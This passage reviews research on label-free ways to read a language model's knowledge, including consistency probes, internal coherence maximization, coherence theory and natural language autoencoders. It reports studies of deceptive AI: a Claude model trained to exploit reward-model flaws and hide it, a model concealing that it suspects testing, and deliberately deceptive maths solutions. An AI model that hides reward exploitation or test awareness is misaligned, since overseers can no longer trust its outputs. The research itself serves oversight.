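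The probes may have been responding to something other than truth. The pairs contrast harmful with harmless views, and many are value judgements with no agreed truth value. A probe that detects offensive content would pass. So would a probe that tracks what a polite person would say, because a polite person rejects the opposite of whatever they accept. Even at the layers with at least 75% accuracy, the larger models' median contradiction index was 0.41. This is closer to the 0.50 of a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything than to the 0.17 of a clear believer.

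Sadiekh and colleagues say they don't aim to make probes more accurate. Researchers can use their measures to detect an incoherent probe, which is useful when labels are scarce. But the measures don't steer the search away from a distractor, and they can't distinguish a model's beliefs from those of a coherent character.

### Removing the effect of the instruction

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, start from a different problem, which is that a probe's performance can depend on how the question is worded. They let a model answer a question and then ask it whether the answer is correct. A linear probe on the final layer, trained with labels under this instruction, has an AUROC of 0.815. When they instead ask whether the same answer is *incorrect*, that probe's AUROC drops to 0.650.

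Another simplified model shows how this can happen. Let *j* be +1 if the model judges the answer correct and −1 if it doesn't. Let *r* be +1 if it is about to write "Yes" and −1 if it is about to write "No". Suppose the activations are:

$$\mathbf{h} = j\,\mathbf{g} + r\,\mathbf{e}$$

With the ordinary question, *r* always equals *j*, so a probe cannot separate the judgement from the answer and learns the direction **g** + **e**. With the negated question, *r* equals −*j* and the activations are *j*(**g** − **e**). If **g** and **e** are at right angles, the probe's score is then *j*(|**g**|² − |**e**|²), which is zero when **g** and **e** are equally long and has the opposite sign to *j* when **e** is longer.

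The repair measures **e** without labels. For each input, Jang and colleagues subtract the activations under one instruction from those under another. In the simplified model, the difference between the ordinary and the negated question is 2*j***e**, because the judgement cancels. Repeating this over many inputs and several pairs of instructions gives a large collection of differences. After centring them, the team finds the few directions in which they vary most and keeps only as many as it can recover from either half of the data, usually about eight. If the columns of a matrix *E* contain these directions and **p** is the original probe, the corrected probe is:

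$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{corrected}} = (I - EE^{T})\,\mathbf{p}$$

This deletes the part of the probe that lies along the directions in *E*. In the simplified model, it leaves **g**, which gives the right score under both questions. In the real models, about half of the probe's squared length lay along these directions.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and four sets of mathematical, scientific and general-knowledge questions, in 14 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives average AUROCs.

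| Instruction | Original probe | Corrected probe | Labelled probe trained on that instruction | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it correct?", Yes or No | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.788 |
| "Is it incorrect?", Yes or No | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Answer "No" if correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| Answer "False" if correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| Answer "0" if correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

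For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, the original probe's AUROC under the negated question was 0.174, so it mostly gave the opposite of the right answer. The correction raised the AUROC to 0.829. The original probe failed mainly where a model reversed its answers as instructed, while the model's own answers failed where it didn't. The simplified model predicts where the probe fails, because the probe goes wrong only if *r* actually changes sign.

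The estimate of *E* used none of the four unusual instructions in the table, but it did use pairs of ordinary and negated questions from two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a response is safe. Under the negated question, the corrected probe reaches only 0.733 when those pairs are left out, compared with 0.801 when *E* is estimated from them alone. The correction therefore generalises from one task to another, provided someone has anticipated that the instructions might contain a negation.

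Deleting random directions had no effect, and deleting the directions of greatest overall variance made the probe worse. Reading an earlier layer is a simpler repair from the same paper, and it gets most of the benefit. Halfway through the network, an uncorrected probe scores 0.786 under the ordinary question and 0.783 under the negated one. The problem begins in later layers, where the model turns its judgement into an answer. Mallen and colleagues had also found that middle layers were the best place to read an answer that the model doesn't give.

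### Where the labels are

The team trained the probe in this table on benchmark labels, so it is not label-free despite the title. Only the directions it removes come from unlabelled comparisons. A baseline trained with labels under two response formats does about as well, scoring 0.794 under the negated question. The method therefore avoids the need to label a second set of activations, but it still needs labels to establish what is true.

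Jang and colleagues also trained a version without benchmark labels, which divides the training examples by the model's own "Yes" or "No" answer to the ordinary question and removes the same directions. They then measured how well the probe predicts that answer from the activations under the negated question. The median AUROC was 0.354 without the correction and 0.925 with it. On examples where a model gave contradictory verdicts to the two questions, the corrected probe predicted the ordinary verdict with a median AUROC of 0.953.

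This is good evidence that a judgement can persist in the activations while the output contradicts it. But the probe learns to predict the model's ordinary answers, so it doesn't help when those answers are wrong or dishonest. Burns wanted a label-free method partly because a model's outputs may only reflect what people would say, and in that case this probe would recover the human simulator.

There is some evidence that models use what the labelled probe finds. Schouten and Bloem distinguish between directions that separate true texts from false ones and directions that change how the model treats a statement when its activations are shifted along them. Jang and colleagues found that their uncorrected probe direction does both. Shifting the activations along it three quarters of the way through the network made the model more likely to judge an answer correct in all 14 combinations under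 the ordinary question, while random directions had almost no effect. But a model playing a character would also need to represent that character's verdict in order to write it down.

The correction removes only the distractors that change with the instruction. A word planted in the question, or Alice's opinion about a film, is the same under both instructions, so it cancels out of the differences along with the judgement. The correction therefore doesn't remove these distractors, and a label-free search on the same activations could still return one of them.

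### Adding conditions or changing the evidence

Paraphrase invariance and the comparison of opposed statements are further consistency conditions, so premise 4 applies to them directly. The twin that takes *E* for granted gives all paraphrases of a statement the same probability and gives opposed statements complementary probabilities. Cluster normalisation uses the way activations fall into groups rather than a further consistency condition, but only to prepare the activations for the same search as before.

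Unlike the other repairs, comparing instructions uses information about how activations change when the question stays fixed and its context varies. Jang and colleagues varied the wording and the meaning of the response. One could also vary the character who gives it. If the same question appears with an engineer, a salesman and a conspiracy theorist, the differences in activations should reveal the directions that represent each character's view. A probe without those directions would have to rely on what stays the same across characters.

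The comparison itself would need no labels, and the approach would fit the evidence that some knowledge in the Alice and Bob models persists across characters. But it would miss mistakes that all the characters share. The engineers who expect the cable to last until 2050 and the salesman who expects it to last forever both deny that it will fail before 2040, so switching between them would not reveal that the model calculates a failure in 2037. Exposing that error would require a character who knows as much about the cable as the model does, and researchers would need some way to tell that the model was simulating one.

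## Label-free methods that do not train a consistency probe

All the repairs so far search a model's activations for a direction. In June 2025, Jiaxin Wen, Collin Burns and colleagues published *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which describes a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM has a pretrained model label a dataset and then fine-tunes the model on those labels, without reading its activations. The team presents ICM as a way around the problem that Farquhar and colleagues had raised for CCS.

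### How ICM labels a dataset

Each example is a claim such as "San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston", followed by "I think this claim is". ICM fills in "True" or "False". Nobody supplies correct answers, although the wording specifies what kind of judgement the model should make.

A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others. To measure this, ICM puts the other labelled examples into the prompt and reads off the probability the model gives to the label it left out. If *x*ᵢ is a claim, *y*ᵢ its label and *D* the whole labelled dataset, mutual predictability is:

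$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_{i} \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right)$$

Random labels score poorly because knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. ICM's score links the questions to one another, so the theorems about the CCS losses don't apply to it.

Labelling everything "True" would be an easy way to cheat, since a model that sees "True" after every example will confidently predict it again. ICM therefore also counts contradictions, *I*(*D*). Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, and response A can't be better than response B while B is better than A. The overall score is:

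$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - I(D)$$

The weight α sets the balance between the two parts. The team illustrates the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table shows scores for four ways of labelling them, calculated from invented probabilities. Each contradictory pair counts twice because the team's formula includes it in both orders.

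| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | 𝒫 | *I* | *U* with α = 1 | *U* with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

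The second row contains no contradictions and follows a single pattern, but the pattern is backwards. It scores worse than the first row only because the model already associates "harmless" with honesty. ICM can therefore use the model's understanding of the words to determine which label means "true", whereas CCS does not determine this.

The last column uses the team's starting value of α for its searches. At that value, with the formula as written, contradictions lower the score so little that labelling everything "True" scores highest. The team found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so its search also removes them directly.

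Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few random examples, usually eight, at random.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds more likely in light of the labels so far. The example may already have a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts another, try the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
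4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it changes the score by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability *e*^(Δ/*T*). The "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls during the search, so the search accepts fewer and fewer such changes.

The search needs about two to four attempts per example. When the team deliberately started it with entirely wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately.

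### Results against human labels

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other datasets. The model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct in GSM8K, and which of two responses is more helpful and harmless in Alpaca. The table gives accuracy in per cent. All columns except zero-shot prompting and CCS show accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from the named source.

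| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | Dataset's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

These figures are far better than any from label-free probing, and the team writes that it was initially very skeptical of them. One team member replicated the findings with separate code on another model. The comparison with CCS isn't like for like, since ICM retrains the model and CCS only reads its activations. However, the team gave CCS an advantage by using the correct answers to choose its best layer and direction.

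On Alpaca, ICM beats human supervision by 2.5 points. Each training example has only one person's label, while the test answers are the majority vote of four people, so part of ICM's advantage may come from noise in the human training labels.

The ICM team also compared its labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and the model did better with the ICM labels. The team suspects this is because the ICM labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes fit that understanding too, as they would if the labels followed some simulated belief instead of the model's knowledge.

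The team then tried a task on which models are better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one by the man. Five human annotators were 60% accurate on the test examples. ICM reached about 80%, as did training on the correct labels. This is good evidence that the method isn't limited to what people could have told the model. But writers often state their gender online, so the pretraining text probably contained many correct answers that the annotators couldn't supply. The questions that motivated Burns are different because nobody has written down the correct answers to them.

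ICM can also help to train a chat assistant. The first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025) describes a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained this way, which another Claude model preferred to one trained with human labels. The January 2026 revision repeats the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and the team used those labels to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. On average, it matched an assistant trained on production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

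This is impressive as a training method, but it provides little evidence about latent knowledge. A third model, a reward model built on Claude 4 Opus, scored the assistants' responses. A response can score well by being helpful and pleasant, so a model that can predict what people like to hear would have an advantage.

In the forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a commenter describes ICM as an attempt to elicit a model's true beliefs in average cases. The commenter's enthusiasm for it as a practical solution depends on how well it works when a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else, a case that none of the experiments above tests.

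### Poems about the sun

The team designed one task to make ICM fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

The team chose the task because no method could have done well on it without being told about the preference. They conclude that ICM can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the pretrained model. In doing so, they concede much of premise 2, because what ICM finds still depends on prominence, although prominence here means what the model associates with the words of the task rather than variance in the activations.

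The poem task also shows a fairly harmless kind of failure, because checking a handful of known answers would reveal it. Labels that followed "widely believed" instead of "true" could be just as mutually predictable, and the same check would not reveal them.

### What simpler methods recover

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied which components of ICM mattered. They built simpler methods from its parts, tested them on the same datasets, and measured how far each one closed the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correctly labelled examples.

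Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap. The examples show the model what the task looks like and how to answer, which evidently matters more than whether the labels are correct. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label performed within a percentage point of correct labels. On GSM8K, random labels reached at most about 61%, compared with 68% for correct ones.

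Bootstrapping did better. The model labels some examples without help, then labels a second batch with eight of those labels in its prompt. The labels from the second batch go into the final prompt. When the researchers also removed contradictions after each round, bootstrapping closed 83–100% of the gap, and a similar procedure for fine-tuning closed 91–99%. Neither method directly optimises mutual predictability, although labels that the model predicts from earlier labels will tend to be predictable from one another.

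These results make ICM's match with true labels less remarkable, because methods that take little compute nearly match them too. The match may also depend on the size of the training set. The original experiments used 2,000 to 2,600 training examples. With about 30,000, accuracy from fine-tuning on correct labels rose by roughly ten points on GSM8K and Alpaca. The label-free methods improved less, and most didn't improve at all. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't run ICM at this size, so they only suggest that it might fall behind as well.

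Their explanation is that a large labelled dataset teaches the model something new, while a small one mainly brings out what it can already do. That is consistent with ICM being a good elicitation method. But it also makes matching 2,000 correct labels an easy standard to meet, since those labels added little beyond a description of the task.

The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. The ICM paper describes its constraint as forbidding two different answers from both being true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the constraint used the correct labels, requiring answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label and answers with opposite correct labels to get opposite ones. If a question has two true and two false answers, only two of the 16 ways to label them satisfy this constraint, so a model that labels any one of them correctly must also get the other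 three right. Accuracy of 91% on common misconceptions would have helped show whether ICM copies human errors, but this leak makes the figure hard to use.

Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM on two datasets with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65%, then drifted down to 60%. They had confirmed their settings with the original authors, and other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at its peak would require correct labels to locate the peak.

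They found a smaller flaw in the original prompts, which ended with a stray space. Llama models rarely encounter a space followed by a separate word, so the space made them more likely to predict a number. Removing it improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random examples by more. On author gender, they measured zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, against 65% in the original experiments. Many correct examples raised it only to 78%, so any elicitation method had little room to improve it.

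### Why consistency helps here

Consistency contributes more to these newer methods than it did to CCS. Shrivastava and colleagues list consistency and bootstrapping as the two most useful parts of ICM. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot answers with the contradictions removed was enough to nearly match training on correct labels.

In the ICM team's own tests, removing the consistency constraint made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label. The team therefore considers mutual predictability more important and sees consistency mainly as a way to prevent this collapse, much as Burns and colleagues saw the confidence loss in CCS.

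Both findings follow from how the constraint works. Suppose the model is biased towards "True" and gives two conflicting solutions to a maths problem truth scores of 2.0 and 0.5. Any score above zero counts as "True", so the model accepts both. Enforcing consistency keeps the first solution and rejects the second. Because the solutions are now compared with each other instead of judged separately, a bias that affects both equally cancels out. Normalisation and calibration have a similar effect on the answer words in the 2022 experiments.

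This improves the labels whenever the model's scores already lean towards the right answer. If the scores lean towards longer responses instead, the same constraint will consistently pick the longer one. The method therefore doesn't undermine Premise 1, that consistency doesn't distinguish truth from other concepts, because the constraint reinforces whatever concept the model is already applying.

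Shrivastava and colleagues tested a probe based on mutual predictability, which looks for labels that can be predicted from each other using the activations. It did about as well as CCS. They explain that, for probes, mutual predictability amounts to separating two groups by as wide a margin as possible, which is also what CCS's confidence loss does. So ICM's advantage over CCS probably comes from using the whole language model to make the predictions, including all it has learned about what words mean.

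### Coherence under a pretrained model's prior

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as:

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 P\left(y_n \mid x_n,\; (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{n-1},y_{n-1})\right)$$

Each answer is now conditioned only on the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint probability of the whole set of answers, so χ is the logarithm of that probability. This assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference, which is only roughly true of language models. ICM conditions each answer on all the others, which can give a different result.

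Suppose 10% of writers accept all three of a set of myths, everyone else rejects all three, and a model has learned these frequencies. Given any two of the labels, the model can predict the third with certainty, whether the labels accept the myths or reject them. Both sets of labels therefore get a mutual predictability of zero, the highest possible. Coherence is higher for rejecting the myths (log₂ 0.9 = −0.15) than for accepting them (log₂ 0.1 = −3.32). Qiu and colleagues compare this weakness of mutual predictability to an old worry in philosophy that beliefs which only support each other are circular.

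Minus χ is also, rounded up, the number of bits needed to write down the answers using the model's predictions. Preferring answers with a short description is a form of regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions that keeps a learner from fitting noise. Given *N* labelled questions, the theory chooses the set of answers π that maximises:

$$\text{accuracy on the labelled questions} - \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

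*P*(π) is the probability of those answers under some prior, meaning the learner's expectations before it sees the labels, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The main theorem is that, when δ is very small, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest for the prior closest to the distribution that generates the data. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation to that distribution.

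They acknowledge that the theorem optimises a lower bound in the worst case, so another penalty might still do better in practice, and they haven't run the comparison. The theorem also applies to a search that uses labels as well as coherence. They conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that optimising coherence alone can be equivalent because the pretrained model has already absorbed the labels in its training text.

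The account counters one part of the underdetermination argument, because a pretrained model's prior makes some sets of answers more probable than others and gives arbitrary sets very low probability.

But the prior then has to favour the model's knowledge over what people believe, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. In the theorem, accuracy is the chance of agreeing with answers drawn from the data-generating distribution. If the data are texts that people wrote, this is agreement with what people write. If 60% of writers in the example instead accepted all three myths, accepting them would score −0.74 and rejecting them −1.32. The search would then return the myths, which would be a success by the theory's definition.

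Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that coherence optimisation would find "coherent-but-false" answers such as conspiracy theories. They reply that most such answers are improbable under the prior because they contradict the pretraining data, and that better reasoning models will detect contradictions that the data don't make obvious. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the best set of answers. The reply works for the myths that 10% of writers accept, but it is much weaker for a common error, especially one that people have never had reason to doubt. For example, most of the engineers who have written about the bridge cable expect it to last until 2050.

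So the theory mostly moves the problem to the prior, which is still useful because researchers can compare priors. Shrivastava and colleagues reach a similar view from experiments. They see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to recover superhuman knowledge from powerful models, since the techniques may fail when human beliefs are consistent and salient but wrong. They emphasize that their datasets were close to ideal, with balanced answers and no feature more salient than the truth. Later stress tests drop those conditions.

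Qiu and colleagues do report one experiment in which coherence catches errors that a direct judgement misses. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to applied maths problems and for convincing but incorrect ones. They used a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the judge, and it assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. The researchers then measured how much the probability of solutions to about five related problems rose when the model scored them together. It rose more for the honest solutions.

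They conclude that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. This goes too far, because they asked GPT-5 for convincing errors, not for errors that fit together across problems. A liar who worked out the consequences of a single false assumption would be harder to catch, like the simulated twin that takes *E* for granted. They acknowledge that naturally occurring or adversarially trained deception might not show the same pattern.

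### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders use neither true-or-false labels nor a consistency condition. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbaliser receives an activation vector **h** and writes a text *z* about it. A reconstructor receives only the text and produces a vector R(*z*), its attempt to recover the original. Training reduces the average squared error:

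$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^{2}$$

The hope is that if the activations can be recovered from a text, the text will describe what they contain. The verbaliser's output can include something that nobody thought to ask about, but unlike a truth probe, the verbaliser doesn't classify a chosen statement as true or false.

The best evidence that the verbaliser recovers latent knowledge comes from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the flaws from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. Auditing agents using the verbaliser could work out that the model knew it was exploiting such flaws, even without access to its training data, and the verbaliser sometimes named the study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already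 contained traces of those documents, and some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Signs of suspicion in the texts became rarer when they made the tests more realistic, and more common when they pushed the activations towards test awareness. They point out that they can't check the texts against what the model actually believes, because nobody can observe that. The texts also contain many false details about the input, though their general themes are more reliable.

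The training objective also has an underdetermination problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. The experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* support this claim. The verbaliser normally starts by imitating another model's guesses about what a language model might be thinking. When the experimenters replaced those guesses with entirely implausible ones, the trained system reconstructed activations nearly as well, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

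A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the text is true, much as a low CCS loss doesn't show that a probe has found knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system by Chalnev whose texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better.

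## Whether methods that use labels escape the same failures

Premise 5 is that researchers would do better to work on something other than label-free methods. This comparison fails if the alternatives follow the same distractors.

When people can label questions reliably, a probe trained on those labels is usually more accurate than a label-free one, so there is little reason to do without labels. When people can't, a critic of label-free methods has two options. One is to collect labels anyway and accept that some will be wrong, perhaps in ways that most people share. The other is easy-to-hard generalization, which means training a probe on easy questions with reliable labels and relying on it for hard questions that have none. It would be unfair to compare label-free methods with a probe trained on correct answers to the hard questions, because nobody has those answers.

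In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues compared label-free methods with easy-to-hard generalization on data that lack some of the conveniences of ordinary benchmarks.

### How the comparison worked

They assumed that a developer has a pretrained model, unlabelled hard examples and much easier labelled ones. The easy examples were statements that one number is larger than another. The hard ones included maths problems, political claims and shell commands (typed instructions to a computer). They tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, which judged each claim without first reasoning in writing.

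| Method | Labels it uses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None | Asks the model directly |
| Bootstrapping | None | Puts the model's own earlier answers in the prompt as examples |
| CCS and contrast-pair PCA | None | Search the activations on the hard examples |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy examples | Trains on number comparisons only |
| CCS plus easy labels | Easy examples | Adds the CCS loss on hard examples to an ordinary loss on easy ones |
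| Ensembles | None, or easy examples | Combine many probes |
| Ceilings | Hard examples | Put correct answers in the prompt, or train a labelled probe on them |

The set-up slightly favours CCS because all the probes use the layer where CCS had done best on the ordinary maths problems, and identifying that layer requires knowing the correct answers.

### Professors, punctuation and politics

The first experiments used the 8B model and the GSM8K maths problems. Each prompt gave a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution and asked whether the first was better. In one version, the user added that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In other versions, one randomly chosen solution had extra exclamation and question marks, or was written in the past or future tense.

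The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Most methods stayed within five points of their normal accuracy with extra punctuation, and within two with a changed tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it was the most prominent of the three features. They did not measure prominence separately, though, so they infer it from the same drop in accuracy that it is meant to explain.

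Farquhar and colleagues had already shown that an opinion in the prompt can mislead label-free probes. The new finding is that methods trained on easy labels suffered too. But a professor's answer is normally good evidence, and nothing in the prompt indicated that this one was right only half the time. An 8B model that can't work through the problem might sensibly favour the professor's answer. If so, the probes may have correctly read the model's mistaken conclusion from the text.

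The second test used the LIAR dataset, without a planted distractor. The dataset contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. These labels are uncorrelated, so a method can't score well on one by tracking the other. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched the leaning labels more closely. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA directions still matched the leaning labels more closely.

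A small model may not know whether a politician's claim was accurate, but it can often infer the speaker's leaning from the wording. Missing knowledge could therefore explain why the methods did badly on factual correctness. Reporting political leaning instead is still a failure, because a user would have no way to tell that the scores meant something else.

In the third dataset, Civil Comments, the task was to judge whether comments on news sites were toxic or sexually explicit. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the scores from every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better. Missing knowledge is a less likely explanation here, because the answer depends only on the text.

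The easy labels probably failed here because the easy examples were comparisons of numbers, which have no political leaning and aren't toxic. A probe that responds to political leaning as well as truth makes no extra mistakes on them, so training doesn't penalize it for responding to political leaning. Labels can only rule out a distractor that varies independently of truth in the labelled examples.

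### Training data with few bad examples

Much of what safety researchers would like to use such methods for is looking for rare events, such as an AI system running malicious code, so nearly all the available examples are harmless. This should be a serious problem for CCS, because normalisation assumes that the average of the "Yes" texts is unrelated to truth.

The simplified model from earlier sections makes the problem precise. Let *s* be +1 for a correct claim and −1 for an incorrect one, and let a fraction *q* of the training claims be correct. Normalisation now also subtracts the average of *s*, which is 2*q* − 1, so the difference between the two halves of a pair, along the truth direction **t**, is:

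$$\tilde{\phi}(x^{+}) - \tilde{\phi}(x^{-}) = 2\left[s - (2q-1)\right]\mathbf{t}$$

The variance due to truth is proportional to 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the fraction of claims that are correct. If 99% of the claims are correct, this variance is 4% of its value in a balanced dataset. If all the claims are correct, or all are incorrect, the variance is zero, and normalisation removes the truth signal along with the answer word.

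On GSM8K, only half of this prediction came true. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. When all were incorrect, both did at least as well as on balanced data, a result Canavan and colleagues call surprising. Perhaps the model represents some wrong solutions as more wrong than others, so some variation along **t** remains, while its representations of correct solutions are more alike.

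The shell commands were a more realistic test. Each example was a sequence of ten commands written mostly by GPT-4o mini, which was either doing an assigned task honestly or also trying to download and run a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70B model. On the 8B model its AUROC was only 0.67, while CCS reached about 0.75 there when the training data were balanced.

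The 0.87 result is the study's best evidence for premise 5, though it is a single result and comes only from the larger model. The probe's training data contained no shell commands, and because the probe wasn't trained on the target data, the imbalance in that data couldn't affect it.

The data also have a flaw that could let a method get some of the answers right by recognising who wrote the commands. In 58% of the safe sequences, a weaker model had written at least one command, and this was never true of the malicious ones. In their blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak results on balanced data partly to distractors such as answer length. That explanation is doubtful because the appendix to their paper reports that safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths.

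### Questions without a right answer

A useful method should give intermediate scores both to questions that are too hard for the model and to questions that have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues tested for this on the 70B model by mixing solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership.

They measured how much of the total variation in the scores came from the maths problems. If *G* stands for the maths scores, *P* for the political scores, and μ for their averages, relative confidence is:

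$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

This measure is 1 if every political claim gets the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. All the label-free and easy-to-hard methods stayed below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems. When the two average scores are equal, a value below 0.6 means that the political scores were at least 82% as spread out as the maths scores.

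The methods failed in different ways. CCS mainly separated maths from politics, another case of a search finding a prominent feature unrelated to truth. Bootstrapping classified all the liberal answers as correct. An ensemble of PCA directions weighted with easy labels did poorly on the maths.

A labelled probe did well, but only because the researchers labelled the value judgements and trained it to output 0.5 for them. The easy-to-hard probe had no such examples. It was trained on comparisons of two numbers, which always have a definite answer, so its training never required an uncertain output. The mixture of maths and politics is also artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. Hard and easy scientific questions would resemble each other much more than political slogans resemble maths problems, so it would be harder for CCS to separate the two kinds. That would remove this particular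 error, but it still wouldn't train the probe to express uncertainty.

### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tried two ways to improve on the existing methods. One combined label-free and labelled training. The unlabelled hard examples would show which features are prominent in the task of interest, and the labels on easy examples would rule out those that aren't truth. CCS plus easy labels trains a single probe to minimise both losses together.

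The other was to build an ensemble. If the most prominent feature isn't truth, one of the next hundred may be. The researchers took 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions and added up their scores, with weights chosen in one of two ways:

- Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples.
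- Easy-label weighting combines both ideas. It tests each probe on the number comparisons and gives it a weight proportional to *e* raised to the power (AUROC − 0.5)/0.1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

Both ideas helped in some cases. Ensembles of PCA directions were the only methods to avoid political leaning on LIAR, but they didn't avoid toxicity on Civil Comments. None of the new methods scored above 0.75 on the unbalanced shell commands or above 0.6 in relative confidence.

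Consensus weighting combines the probes' outputs by vote, so if most of the probes respond partly to the same distractor, the vote will reinforce it. The researchers tried rescaling the probes so that those in high-variance directions didn't dominate the vote, but this lowered accuracy on the maths problems with the professor. They also tried normalising within clusters, the fix by Laurito and colleagues that had helped with planted random words. It made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the professor was in the prompt.

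The study didn't fine-tune any models, so it doesn't test internal coherence maximization as its developers used it. It also didn't include weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. Its main source of easy labels was number comparisons. The researchers got similar results when they added other simple datasets, but only in a preliminary test on the maths problems.

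### How far labelled probes transfer

Other researchers have studied in more detail whether a probe trained with labels in one setting works in another. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions. The table gives the number of topics on which the probes did better than chance.

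| Model | Topics, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

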